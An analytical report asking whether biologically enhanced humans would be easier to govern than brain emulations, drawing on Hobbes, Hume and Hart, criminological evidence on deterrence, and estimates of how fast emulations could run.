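# Are biologically enhanced humans easier to govern than brain emulations?

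## The claim and the two kinds of mind it compares

Biological enhancement and brain emulation are two proposed ways of producing human minds more capable than any alive today. An enhanced human is a person who is much more intelligent than they would have been without a biological intervention such as embryo selection or gene editing. An emulation, also called an upload, is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Neither exists yet. Both interest people who worry about superhuman AI and want much smarter humans to exist before anyone builds a superhuman "de novo" AI, meaning one that engineers design or train from scratch instead of copying it from a brain. This report calls that strategy the human-first route. Some of its supporters prefer enhancement to emulation, partly because they think enhanced people would be easier to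 control. An enhanced person has one body, ages, dies and thinks at roughly the speed of everyone else, so police, courts, rivals and voters can still keep that person in check, while a fast emulation that can copy itself might escape their control.

### How to make an enhanced human

The most ambitious plans begin before birth. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the options and favors germline engineering, which means growing a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high intelligence. Researchers find those variants by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test results, then add up the tiny effects into a single prediction called a polygenic score. The next step is to make a cell with an extremely high score, by editing its DNA or by selecting among many embryos or chromosomes, perhaps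 over several rounds. The cell also needs the right epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes an embryo uses as it develops. Nobody knows how to produce that state reliably, and Benson-Tilsen regards this as the main bottleneck.

Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to a third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The goal is higher still, at seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. All of this assumes that effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up far outside the ordinary range, where there is nobody to measure. Editing the brain cells of living adults would avoid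 the wait for a child to grow up, but the edits would miss many cells, and the adults would already be past the learning periods of childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for that method is two or three standard deviations.

By late 2026 parents could buy only something much more modest. The start-up Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits that include intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, and that outside organisations question the method's accuracy. If that is the difference between the lowest embryo and the highest, choosing the highest gains about seven points over choosing at random. Gene editing is less developed.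 Origin Genomics, a New York company, is still testing whether it can repair disease genes safely, according to Stein (2026), *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, writes that large-scale enhancement would also involve artificial wombs and laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, which researchers have produced in mice but not in humans. He expects wide use to take 15 to 30 years and the children to need at least 20 more to grow up, so they would not change much for 40 to 50 years or more.

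### How to make an emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

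Emulating a brain has to begin while the brain is alive, with recordings of how its neurons behave. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them, which destroys the brain. Software then traces the neurons to give a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modellers build a network with that wiring, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a real or simulated body. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but even at $100, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion. The wiring may also not be enough, because the proteins in neurons' membranes shape how a neuron responds to its inputs, there are many kinds, and current scans mostly miss them. In the dialogue *Does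 davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, about a plan to produce human uploads before 2040, one participant puts the chance that these proteins will be a blocker at about 70%.

The most advanced work in late 2026 was on the fruit fly. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that the model cannot form a memory because its connections never change. A map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system followed in September, and *5 amazing visuals* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents it as joint work by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and others. Hobbyists soon used the map to play video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined those demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".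 A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess or fit the rest. Flies are also easier to model from a connectome than mammals are, because wiring settles much of what a fly's brain does, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. In humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report one mapped cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

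### Why anyone wants them before superhuman AI

Supporters of the human-first route think that people as they are now may be unable to solve alignment, the problem of building an AI that reliably acts on its makers' intended aims. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that some tasks allow only one attempt. If a badly designed superhuman AI kills everyone, nobody can learn from the mistake, so the designers have to work out a safe design beforehand by thinking, and better thinkers would help. A world with millions of geniuses working on diseases and energy would also have less reason to gamble on AI.

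The case for emulation starts from the same shortage of good alignment research, but instead of making the researchers more productive, "we 'simply' run them faster", in the words of the uploading dialogue. A mind that began as a human being might also offer more assurance of decent aims than a language model does. Emulation's speed attracts its supporters and is a large part of why the other camp is nervous.

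AI developers may build superhuman AI before either route is ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour enhancement, but they write in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that the technology is in its infancy and has no realistic chance of keeping up with unrestrained AI. The comparison between enhanced humans and emulations therefore matters most if the world manages to hold superhuman AI back for some decades and has to decide how to use that time.

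### The claim in its holders' words

In *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky about enhancement as an alternative to racing toward AI. In an online discussion of the interview in January 2025, one commenter preferred emulation and hoped that a group of emulations could improve themselves together, sharing new hardware so that none pulled ahead. Another commenter, whose company works on gene editing, disagreed, writing that genetically engineered people could be very smart, "but they can't make a million copies of themselves in a few hours". This commenter worried that emulations might "FOOM", forum slang for a runaway burst of self-improvement, whereas biology has "natural speed limits". Benson-Tilsen gives a related reason to think emulation is riskier, which is that skull size limits an enhanced brain and nothing similar limits an emulated one.

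Those remarks are short, and most fuller versions of the argument compare enhanced humans with AI instead of emulations. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that a government running at human speed can legislate better for slow biological improvement than for AI. It adds that power would be less concentrated, because enhanced children would grow up in many families, schools and countries with no single owner. In another forum exchange, one writer held that intelligence amplification would concentrate power less than artificial general intelligence would. A sceptic granted that it would at least be slower, "being bound to human dynamics", but replied that the problems would be the same. These arguments apply to emulations only where an emulation resembles an AI. It does run on computers and is cheap to duplicate, but unlike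 an AI it started out as a person.

Put together, the remarks amount to an argument with four premises.

1. Ordinary checks on people (law, policing, elections, competition, reputation and the need for others' cooperation) rely on certain human limits. A person has one body, thinks at about the same speed as other people, cannot make copies of himself or herself, takes many years to grow up, and dies.
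2. Enhanced humans keep those limits.
3. Emulations lose them.
4. Of two routes to smarter human minds, the more governable one is the safer one to take first.

If all four hold, enhancement should come first. Governability here means how well others can detect, deter, stop and correct what an agent does.

The list of limits omits intelligence, which enhancement is meant to change. Ordinary checks may also depend on the police and the courts being about as clever as the people they deal with. If they do, an enhanced population might achieve regulatory escape, outgrowing its regulators' ability to restrain it, without copying itself or thinking faster. Emulations may also keep some of the limits. Zanichelli and colleagues find that even simplified models of mammalian brains strain current computers when they run in real time, so the first human emulation might well think more slowly than its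 original. And an agent that escapes the ordinary checks could still be governable by other means. For example, a computer's owner can pause a program or restore it from a saved state, which no court can do to a person.

The more governable kind of mind is also the safer one if other things are equal, but they may not be. For example, Benson-Tilsen warns that a partly successful emulation project could give AI developers a major advance. That risk would count against emulation even if every emulation were easy to police.

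### Governability and good values

Whether an agent is governable is a separate question from whether it has good values. A saint with a private army is hard to govern, while a small village can easily govern a thief. Governability matters because nobody can be sure in advance which agents will have good values, and it determines how bad things get when the guess is wrong.

The two questions could favour different routes. An emulation would begin as a copy of an adult whose conduct other people have watched for decades, while an enhanced embryo has no record. This seems to favour emulation on values, but only weakly. Benson-Tilsen expects emulations to be more prone than enhanced humans to drift away from human values, because the deeper brain structures that carry much of our motivation are harder to model accurately, and engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. Even if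 the copy were perfect and the person admirable, others might be unable to stop the emulation if it changed.

Millidge's objection to enhancement concerns values. People have selfish drives, clever sociopaths scheme and stage coups, and power tends to corrupt. Nobody can copy one trustworthy person ten million times either, so each enhanced human is a new risk. A commenter on the reply to Millidge largely accepts this but is not very worried. If 1% of enhanced humans turned out to be psychopaths, the commenter writes, "the other enhanced humans can deal with the psychopaths!", though 10% would be "a bit high". This is a fair point about governability, though the objection was about values, and it requires the decent majority to be about as able as the people it restrains. Benson-Tilsen likewise argues that enhancement helps a moral majority regulate those who break its rules only if it is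 widely available, and that a small group with sole access might get around society's regulation. Access is currently uneven, and D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't.

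## What legal and social checks depend on

The case for enhancement starts from the premise that ordinary checks on people work because humans have certain limits. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and the twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart each considered a version of this idea, that law depends on people being roughly equal in power. Criminologists have since measured how well the parts of enforcement work on unenhanced people.

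### Why rough equality matters

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that although some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Nobody is therefore safe enough to ignore everyone else. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so they compete, distrust each other and strike first. Hobbes concludes that only a common power can keep them in order. The first reason he gives for accepting one is the fear of death.

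Hobbes gives a good reason to think that people are about equally easy to kill, but little reason to think that they are equally clever. Prudence is only experience, he says, "which equal time, equally bestows on all men" who apply themselves to the same things. This assumes that everyone gets about the same amount of experience out of a year. He leaves out science because very few people have it. His remaining evidence, which is close to a joke, is that everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and contentment is usually a sign of fair distribution.

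In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume considers what happens when rough equality fails. He imagines rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks humans ought to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over the peoples they colonised tempted them to see those peoples in the same way, and that they then abandoned even ordinary humanity. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that rough equality is a new condition of justice in the *Enquiry*. Hume's earlier *Treatise* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness.

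Governability depends on the factual half of the argument, which is that if others can't make an agent suffer for what it does, only its own kindness restrains it. It doesn't depend on the view that the weak have no claim to justice, which many readers will reject.

Hart's discussion is in *Laws and Morals*, chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He lists five plain facts that explain why all legal systems share some rules:

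1. Human vulnerability. People can injure and kill each other, so the law restricts violence. If humans had shells like some animals, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.
2. Approximate equality. No individual is powerful enough to dominate the others for long without help.
3. Limited altruism. Angels wouldn't need rules, and devils who didn't care what happened to themselves wouldn't keep them.
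4. Limited resources. Food and shelter are scarce and take work, so there have to be rules about property. People also divide up the work, so they need rules about exchange and promises.
5. Limited understanding and strength of will. Some people will take a quick gain even when the rules serve them better in the long run.

Hart thinks most people would follow such rules without a threat, and that penalties exist mainly to assure those people that others won't take advantage of them. He also stresses that all five facts could have been otherwise.

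Approximate equality matters most here. Hart writes that "even the strongest must sleep at times", and a sleeping person is at the mercy of others. Someone could therefore be far abler than any other individual and still be governable, as long as they couldn't defeat everyone who would combine against them. Past that point, Hart argues, sanctions fail. The weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and rival strongmen would sometimes fight. His real-world example is international relations, where states differed so much in power that for centuries nobody could organise sanctions, and law covered only matters that no state considered vital. Neither Hart nor Hobbes nor Hume estimates how large a gap in ability would produce the same result among individuals.

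### Tying an act to a person

A penalty can restrain offenders only if it falls on the person who committed the offence. This is usually possible because a person has one body, which leaves traces, and one legal identity, which lasts for life.

Denmark's DNA database suggests that making offenders easier to identify can reduce reoffending. In 2005 the country began allowing police to register almost anyone charged with a fairly serious crime, and within months an offender's chance of registration rose from 4% to almost 40%. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, compares people charged before and after the change and estimates that registration cut reoffending in the first year by 42%.

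That figure mixes two effects, because registered offenders may commit fewer crimes but are also easier to catch when they do. To separate them, the researchers looked at charges police filed too soon after the crime for a DNA match to have helped. A fall in those charges could only come from deterrence. They concluded registration made police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender. They also estimated that raising the probability of detection by 1% of its existing level reduced crime by 2.7% over three years.

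Less reliable identification can make it easier to shift a penalty to someone else, as speed cameras in the Australian state of Queensland show. The fine goes to the car's registered owner, who can name someone else as the driver. In July 2022 the state raised the penalty for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit from one demerit point to three, and a driver with 12 points in three years can lose their licence. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) found that owners fined at those speeds through mobile cameras, which may photograph a car from behind, then became 30–60% more likely to name another driver. It found no clear increase for fixed cameras, which photograph the driver from the front.

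The evidence for blame-shifting isn't conclusive. Owners had passed on only about 1.6% of mobile-camera fines before the reform, the immediate jump wasn't statistically significant in the main estimate (p = 0.112), and the records don't show which nominations were false. Still, the difference between the cameras is what one would expect if some owners were passing on their own points. A points system also depends on the driver in today's photograph being the same person, with the same record, as the driver who offended two years ago.

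### Catching people in time

Investigators and offenders normally experience time at the same rate. Danish police can expect to wait four weeks for a DNA result, according to Anker and colleagues. They can tolerate the delay because the suspect experiences the same four weeks and can do only a limited amount in that time.

Even among humans, the police often arrive too late to catch the offender. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reports that faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, probably because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has gone. Nagin thinks police prevent more crime as "sentinels", by standing where someone might otherwise commit an offence, than by catching offenders. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed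 less. In a randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, calls to the police about crime fell by 6–13%.

*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) supports the same conclusion with newer evidence from Fortaleza, Brazil. It examines highly visible police operations in which officers stayed on one stretch of street for more than five hours on average. The operations reduced violent crime. If they had worked by taking offenders off the road, operations with more vehicle seizures should have had larger effects. They didn't, so the study attributes the reduction to deterrence.

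A guard posted on a street can deter only people who have to go there. For offences such as tax evasion, enforcement relies more on records that other people keep. Gauriot and Wisniewska cite earlier research that found almost no evasion on income that a third party reports to the tax office, but substantial evasion on income that people report themselves. Police solve most ordinary crimes through witnesses, victims who know the offender, or catching someone in the act. A much better planner would give police fewer of these chances, so detection probably also depends on people being roughly equal in ability.

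### When a threat is enough to deter

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats the probability of conviction and the size of the penalty as things the public can choose through its spending and its laws. In its simplest form, the model predicts that a threat will deter an offence when

p × c > g

where p is the probability of punishment, c is what punishment costs the offender, and g is the gain from the offence.

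Suppose a thief can steal $1,000 but, if caught, has to return it and pay a $4,000 fine. Getting caught then costs the thief $5,000 compared with getting away. If the chance of capture is 30%, the expected cost is $1,500, and the theft isn't worth it. If the thief reduces the chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to $500 and the theft pays. The state could restore deterrence by raising the fine above $9,000, but if the chance fell to 1%, the fine would have to exceed $99,000, which many thieves could never pay.

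Courts can turn to prison instead. Ten years in prison is a heavy penalty partly because it is a large share of the life most adults have left. A finite life also limits how much courts can take from an offender. If F is the harshest penalty available, on top of losing the gain g, the threat deters a crime only when the chance of capture p is greater than g/(g + F). If the gain is worth 99 times as much to the offender as avoiding that penalty, the chance of capture would have to be over 99%. Someone who might win control of a country could be in roughly that position, so punishment alone is a poor defence against coups.

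The model can also allow for attitudes to risk. In the version that FindLaw gives, a person offends if

P × U(W_f) + (1 − P) × U(W + g) > U(W)

Here P is the probability of punishment, W is present income, W_f is income after punishment, and U measures how much the person values each outcome. Becker argued that if offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, they must enjoy risk. Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that this doesn't follow when a caught offender also loses the gain from the crime. In the theft example, raising the chance of capture by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, adds $100 to the expected cost. Raising the fine by a tenth, from $4,000 to $4,400, adds only $80. The first change adds more because it also makes the thief more likely to lose the $1,000 gain.

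### Certainty and severity

In practice, certainty has a much larger advantage than that arithmetic suggests. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He refers to being caught rather than being punished because punishment requires prosecution, conviction and sentencing as well as arrest, and nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of arrest.

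Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and their results differ:

- In a randomised trial, the threat of jail, even for a short time, made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Jail was close to certain for those who didn't pay.
- In California, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had stood trial for a second serious offence but received a lesser conviction.
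- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect.
- In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably at 18, when harsher adult courts take over.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the adult age for criminal law raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points. The study found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

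One explanation is that people suffer from the arrest itself. Family and friends disapprove, and the person may lose standing or work, whatever the court decides later. Another is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, as noted in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ). A survey in Queensland a year after the speeding reform found that two-thirds of drivers couldn't identify the new lowest speeding bracket.

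The severity of a penalty can still matter. Among Queensland drivers caught by fixed cameras at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, Gauriot and Wisniewska found that the share who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%, after the reform. They found no comparable effect at other speeds, where fines rose but points did not. The threat of losing a licence may deter people more than a fine does. But the fine in the 11–12 km/h band also rose from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, proportionally far more than in any other band, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of the points from that of the fine.

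Researchers have studied the speed of punishment less. A review of perceived risk from the research company NSI (2025) ranks it second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure that speed helps, even in theory, because some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) counts 13 ways punishment might affect offending, eight of which would increase it, and finds mixed evidence for many of them.

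All these results come from ordinary offenders, many of whom misjudge their odds of being caught or act on impulse. A much more intelligent person might judge those odds better, which would make a real threat of punishment more effective, but might also be better at lowering them.

### Restraining people who ignore threats

When people offend anyway, the law can fall back on incapacitation, which means physically restraining offenders to prevent further offences. This works even on someone who doesn't care about punishment, but it depends directly on the offender having only one body. An agent with a second copy elsewhere could be in prison and outside it at the same time.

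Prison doesn't seem to reform people much. Nagin and two co-authors found that, compared with punishments outside prison, it has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. But prisoners age while they serve their sentences, and humans tend to offend less as they get older. Released prisoners aged 40 or over were 56% less likely to be arrested again for violent crime within three years than those aged 24 or under. The National Institute of Justice puts the steep decline in offending at about age 35. It also reports that between 2% and 5% of offenders commit at least half of all crimes. Imprisoning them while they are young could prevent a great deal of crime, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

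It is often hard to tell how much of a change in crime is due to incapacitation. When Uruguay restricted pre-trial detention, its prison population fell and reports of less serious crimes rose. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024) suggests that weaker deterrence and having more offenders free could both have contributed.

### Needing other people

Police and prisons need staff, and a government needs enough people who obey it willingly to force the rest. Hart makes this the foundation of his account, arguing that without some voluntary cooperation, nobody could coerce those who refused. The same need limits anyone trying to seize power, because one person can't guard every building or do every job. Hume argues that if people didn't need others to survive or reproduce, they would have no use for justice and would always put themselves first.

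Social pressure also depends on people needing one another. An employer can refuse to hire someone with a bad reputation, and friends can stop helping them, but this hurts only if the person needs the job or the help and can't start again under another name. Elections also let people withdraw consent, and they rely on each voter being one person with one vote.

Police can sometimes use people's ties to each other to deter violence. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officers called gangs to meetings and warned that if any member committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang. This gave members a reason to restrain each other. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 evaluations of this kind of programme, found an average crime reduction of 23%. Nagin is more cautious, because later assessments of a well-known programme in High Point,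 North Carolina, found much smaller effects than the first reports did.

Dependence protects only those whose cooperation the powerful need. Hart points out that slave-owning societies kept order among the owners while denying the slaves even basic protection. A legal system can oppress people for a long time if it doesn't need their support, so an agent that needs only a few allies may still be free to mistreat everyone else.

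### The checks and the limits they use

| Check | How it restrains people | Human limits it uses | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Links an act to the person who did it | One body, one identity | Several agents fit the same record |
| Detection | Finds the offence while others can still respond | Ordinary speed, rough equality of ability | The offender acts or plans far better than investigators can follow |
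| Legal penalties | Make the expected cost of an offence larger than the gain | One identity, a finite life | The penalty falls on someone else, or lost years cost the offender little |
| Incapacitation | Keeps the offender away from possible victims, often until they are older | One body, a finite life | The offender can act from elsewhere or doesn't age |
| Reputation | Leads others to refuse work, trade or friendship | One identity | The offender can start again under a new name |
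| Rivals and alliances | Let weaker people combine against a stronger one | One body, ordinary speed, rough equality of ability | One agent can outrun or defeat the whole alliance |
| Need for others' labour and consent | Gives workers, officials and soldiers the power to refuse | One body, rough equality of ability | The agent can do their work without them |
| Elections | Allow a majority to remove its rulers | One body, one identity | One agent can produce many voters |

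## Thinking faster than institutions can respond

An emulated suspect might live through years while the police waited four weeks for a DNA result. An emulation's speed-up factor is the number of years it experiences per calendar year, so the delay it experiences is the calendar delay multiplied by this factor.

| Event | Calendar time | At a factor of 10 | At a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
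| Police respond to a call | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | about 7 days |
| One day passes | 1 day | 10 days | about 2.7 years |
| A DNA result comes back | 4 weeks | 40 weeks | about 77 years |
| A court tries the case | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |

An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would have what felt like a week to hide evidence before the first officer arrived, and another 11 months while the detective slept. Human courts could not deal with such a defendant unless they changed how they work. A speed of 10 times human is much less alarming. The offender would gain an extra hour and a half, but the police often arrive too late anyway. The wait for a verdict might feel like five years, but some human defendants wait that long too. Whether speed makes emulations too hard to police and try therefore depends heavily on which factor is more realistic.

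### What limits an emulation's speed

The economist Robin Hanson has written the most detailed account of a world of emulations, which he calls "ems". In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that signals in brain cells change far more slowly than signals in electronic circuits. The brain makes up for this by using many cells in parallel, and a computer with enough parallel parts could go through the same states in less time. He expects hardware costs to rise roughly in line with speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, costs would rise faster than speed, until emulations reached a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

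Present computers are nowhere near these speeds. Simulations usually update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so the computer has 100 microseconds for each update at human speed and 0.1 microseconds at 1,000 times human speed. Light travels only 30 metres in 0.1 microseconds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. Each chip would need about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons, so the emulation could run at five times human speed but not at ten. Beyond 100 times human speed, sending a single message across the network would take up the whole interval between updates, however many chips there were. The largest simulation so far, of 86 billion simplified neurons, ran at about 1/120 of real time, and a mind running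 at that speed would experience a ten-minute wait for the police as five seconds.

Better hardware could raise these limits. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. If emulation speed kept pace with processing power, going from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1,000 would take about ten years. If it kept pace with link capacity, it would take about 31. Chips designed for emulation might reach that speed sooner.

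Distance also limits how fast emulations can usefully run when they work together. According to Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), emulations running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal from London to New York takes at least 19 milliseconds, which emulations at that speed would experience as a 19-second delay.

### The hardware budget

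The available computers limit the number of emulations and their speed together:

N × s ≤ H / c

If an owner has 1,000 times the computation per second that one emulation needs at human speed, the owner can run 1,000 emulations at human speed, 100 at ten times human speed, or one at 1,000 times human speed. Each option produces 1,000 subjective years of thought per calendar year.

Some tasks benefit more from faster thinking than from more thinkers. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone thinking ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Speed matters most when each step depends on the one before, as it often does when a fugitive has to react to what the police have just done.

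Nobody knows c to within a factor of a million. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports figures from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Participants in the study's workshop thought three levels of biological detail most plausible, and these would need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second to run an emulation at human speed. El Capitan, a supercomputer that performs about 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, could run one emulation at 1.7 times human speed if the lowest figure is right, but at about 1/5,700 of human speed if the middle one is. Better software could also lower c without new hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a signal arrives, instead of at every step, could cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude.

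The formula leaves out memory requirements, which favour running a few fast minds over many slow ones. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. A thousand copies need a thousand times the memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalent chips worldwide by the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else.

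It estimates that each emulation would cost $40,000 per hour, or $8,000 per subjective hour at the top speed of five times human speed. If engineers somehow reached 1,000 times human speed at the same price per subjective hour, one emulation would cost $8 million an hour, or about $70 billion a year. The first very fast emulation would therefore belong to a government or a very large company, and it would be hard to hide. Cheaper computing would weaken this protection.

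The computing budget also means that speeding up one emulation uses subjective hours that others could have had, without increasing the total. If a rogue emulation controls 1% of the suitable hardware, everyone else can run emulations for 99 times as many subjective hours. The rogue's advantage is that it can use its hours before anyone else has reacted.

### The speeds Hanson expects

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, puts the common speed between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. The first emulations would run at about human speed. After an early rise, speeds might slowly decline because signals would take longer to cross growing cities.

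One of Hanson's reasons for expecting fast emulations is that workers want the skills they learn when young to stay useful until they retire, and skills go out of date as the economy changes. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that emulations would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double. He thinks an economy of emulations might double every month, and fitting a century into a month would require running at 1,200 times human speed. But the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate the same argument implies only about 7 times human speed. If society held back superhuman AI and introduced emulations slowly, as supporters of the human-first route might want, growth could stay closer to today's rate.

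Other pressures would push speeds up even without such growth. Hanson expects people to use faster emulations when they are racing a competitor, or when one mind has to keep track of a complicated project. The faster side in a negotiation can also out-think the slower one, so he expects bosses to run faster than their staff. But emulations that often talk to humans would run at about human speed, and those that operate machinery would match its speed.

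Hanson's forecasts are unusually detailed, but he doesn't claim much certainty for them. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% regardless. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, finds some of the extrapolations strained. A speedup of 1,000 times is a serious possibility for a mature emulation economy but a poor guess for the first emulations, which are the ones that matter when choosing which route to take first.

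### Waiting for the physical world

A fast mind still has to wait for slow physical events. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of someone thinking at 10,000 times human speed who watches a dropped teacup drift toward the carpet for several hours, though a fall from a table would seem to last only a little over one. The watcher has time to order a new cup but couldn't catch the old one with an ordinary robot arm.

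The same is true of larger projects. If a plan needs L months of thinking and W months of waiting for deliveries, construction or other people, and the two can't overlap, it takes

T = W + L / s

Suppose a plot needs a year of thinking and three months of waiting for deliveries. A human finishes in 15 months. An emulation running 10 times as fast finishes in 4.2 months, and one running 1,000 times as fast finishes in three months and nine hours. The hundredfold increase in speed between the two emulations saves only about five weeks, and investigators still have three months to notice the deliveries.

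Some experiments take far longer than the thinking they require. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. An emulated scientist running at 1,000 times human speed would wait between 83 and 250 subjective years for one batch. It could shorten the wait it experiences by slowing down, then speed up again when something happened. This ability to change speed makes policing harder. An emulation that had run at human speed for years could move to faster hardware when police came for it, so its highest possible speed matters more than its usual one.

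Physical delays offer no protection against a digital crime. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human could do a year's work on breaking into a computer system or preparing a fraud in about nine hours, if the target's computers responded quickly enough. In a physical plot, it could use each delay to work out what investigators might do next. Fast emulations' reliance on factories and people therefore exposes them mainly when they need physical goods, such as weapons or more computers, and somebody is watching the suppliers.

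### Police who are emulations

The authorities could use fast minds too. An emulated detective running at 1,000 times human speed could investigate an emulated suspect running at the same speed, much as a human detective investigates a human suspect. If emulations cluster at common speeds, as Hanson expects, most of them would also have rivals, employers and neighbours who could keep up with them. The ordinary checks on behaviour might then survive among emulations and operate faster.

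Humans would find it harder to keep control of the police. If a human committee met weekly to review an emulated police force running at 1,000 times human speed, the officers would experience 19 years between meetings. In that time, they could change their minds about whom they served or make a deal with the people they were meant to watch, long before the committee learned of it. The committee could appoint faster overseers, but it would then have to trust them. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, partly because a ruler can run faster than everyone else.

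Order among emulations might also do little to protect humans, much as the law in slave-owning societies protected owners rather than slaves. Hanson thinks that humans who own part of the emulation economy could stay rich. Baum finds this too optimistic, because emulations so capable and profit-seeking could trick or threaten these humans into giving up their wealth.

A legal cap on speed would avoid some of these problems, but only if the authorities controlled the hardware. Without a cap, a four-year lead over rivals could become a lead of 4,000 subjective years.

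### Trading halts as a partial model

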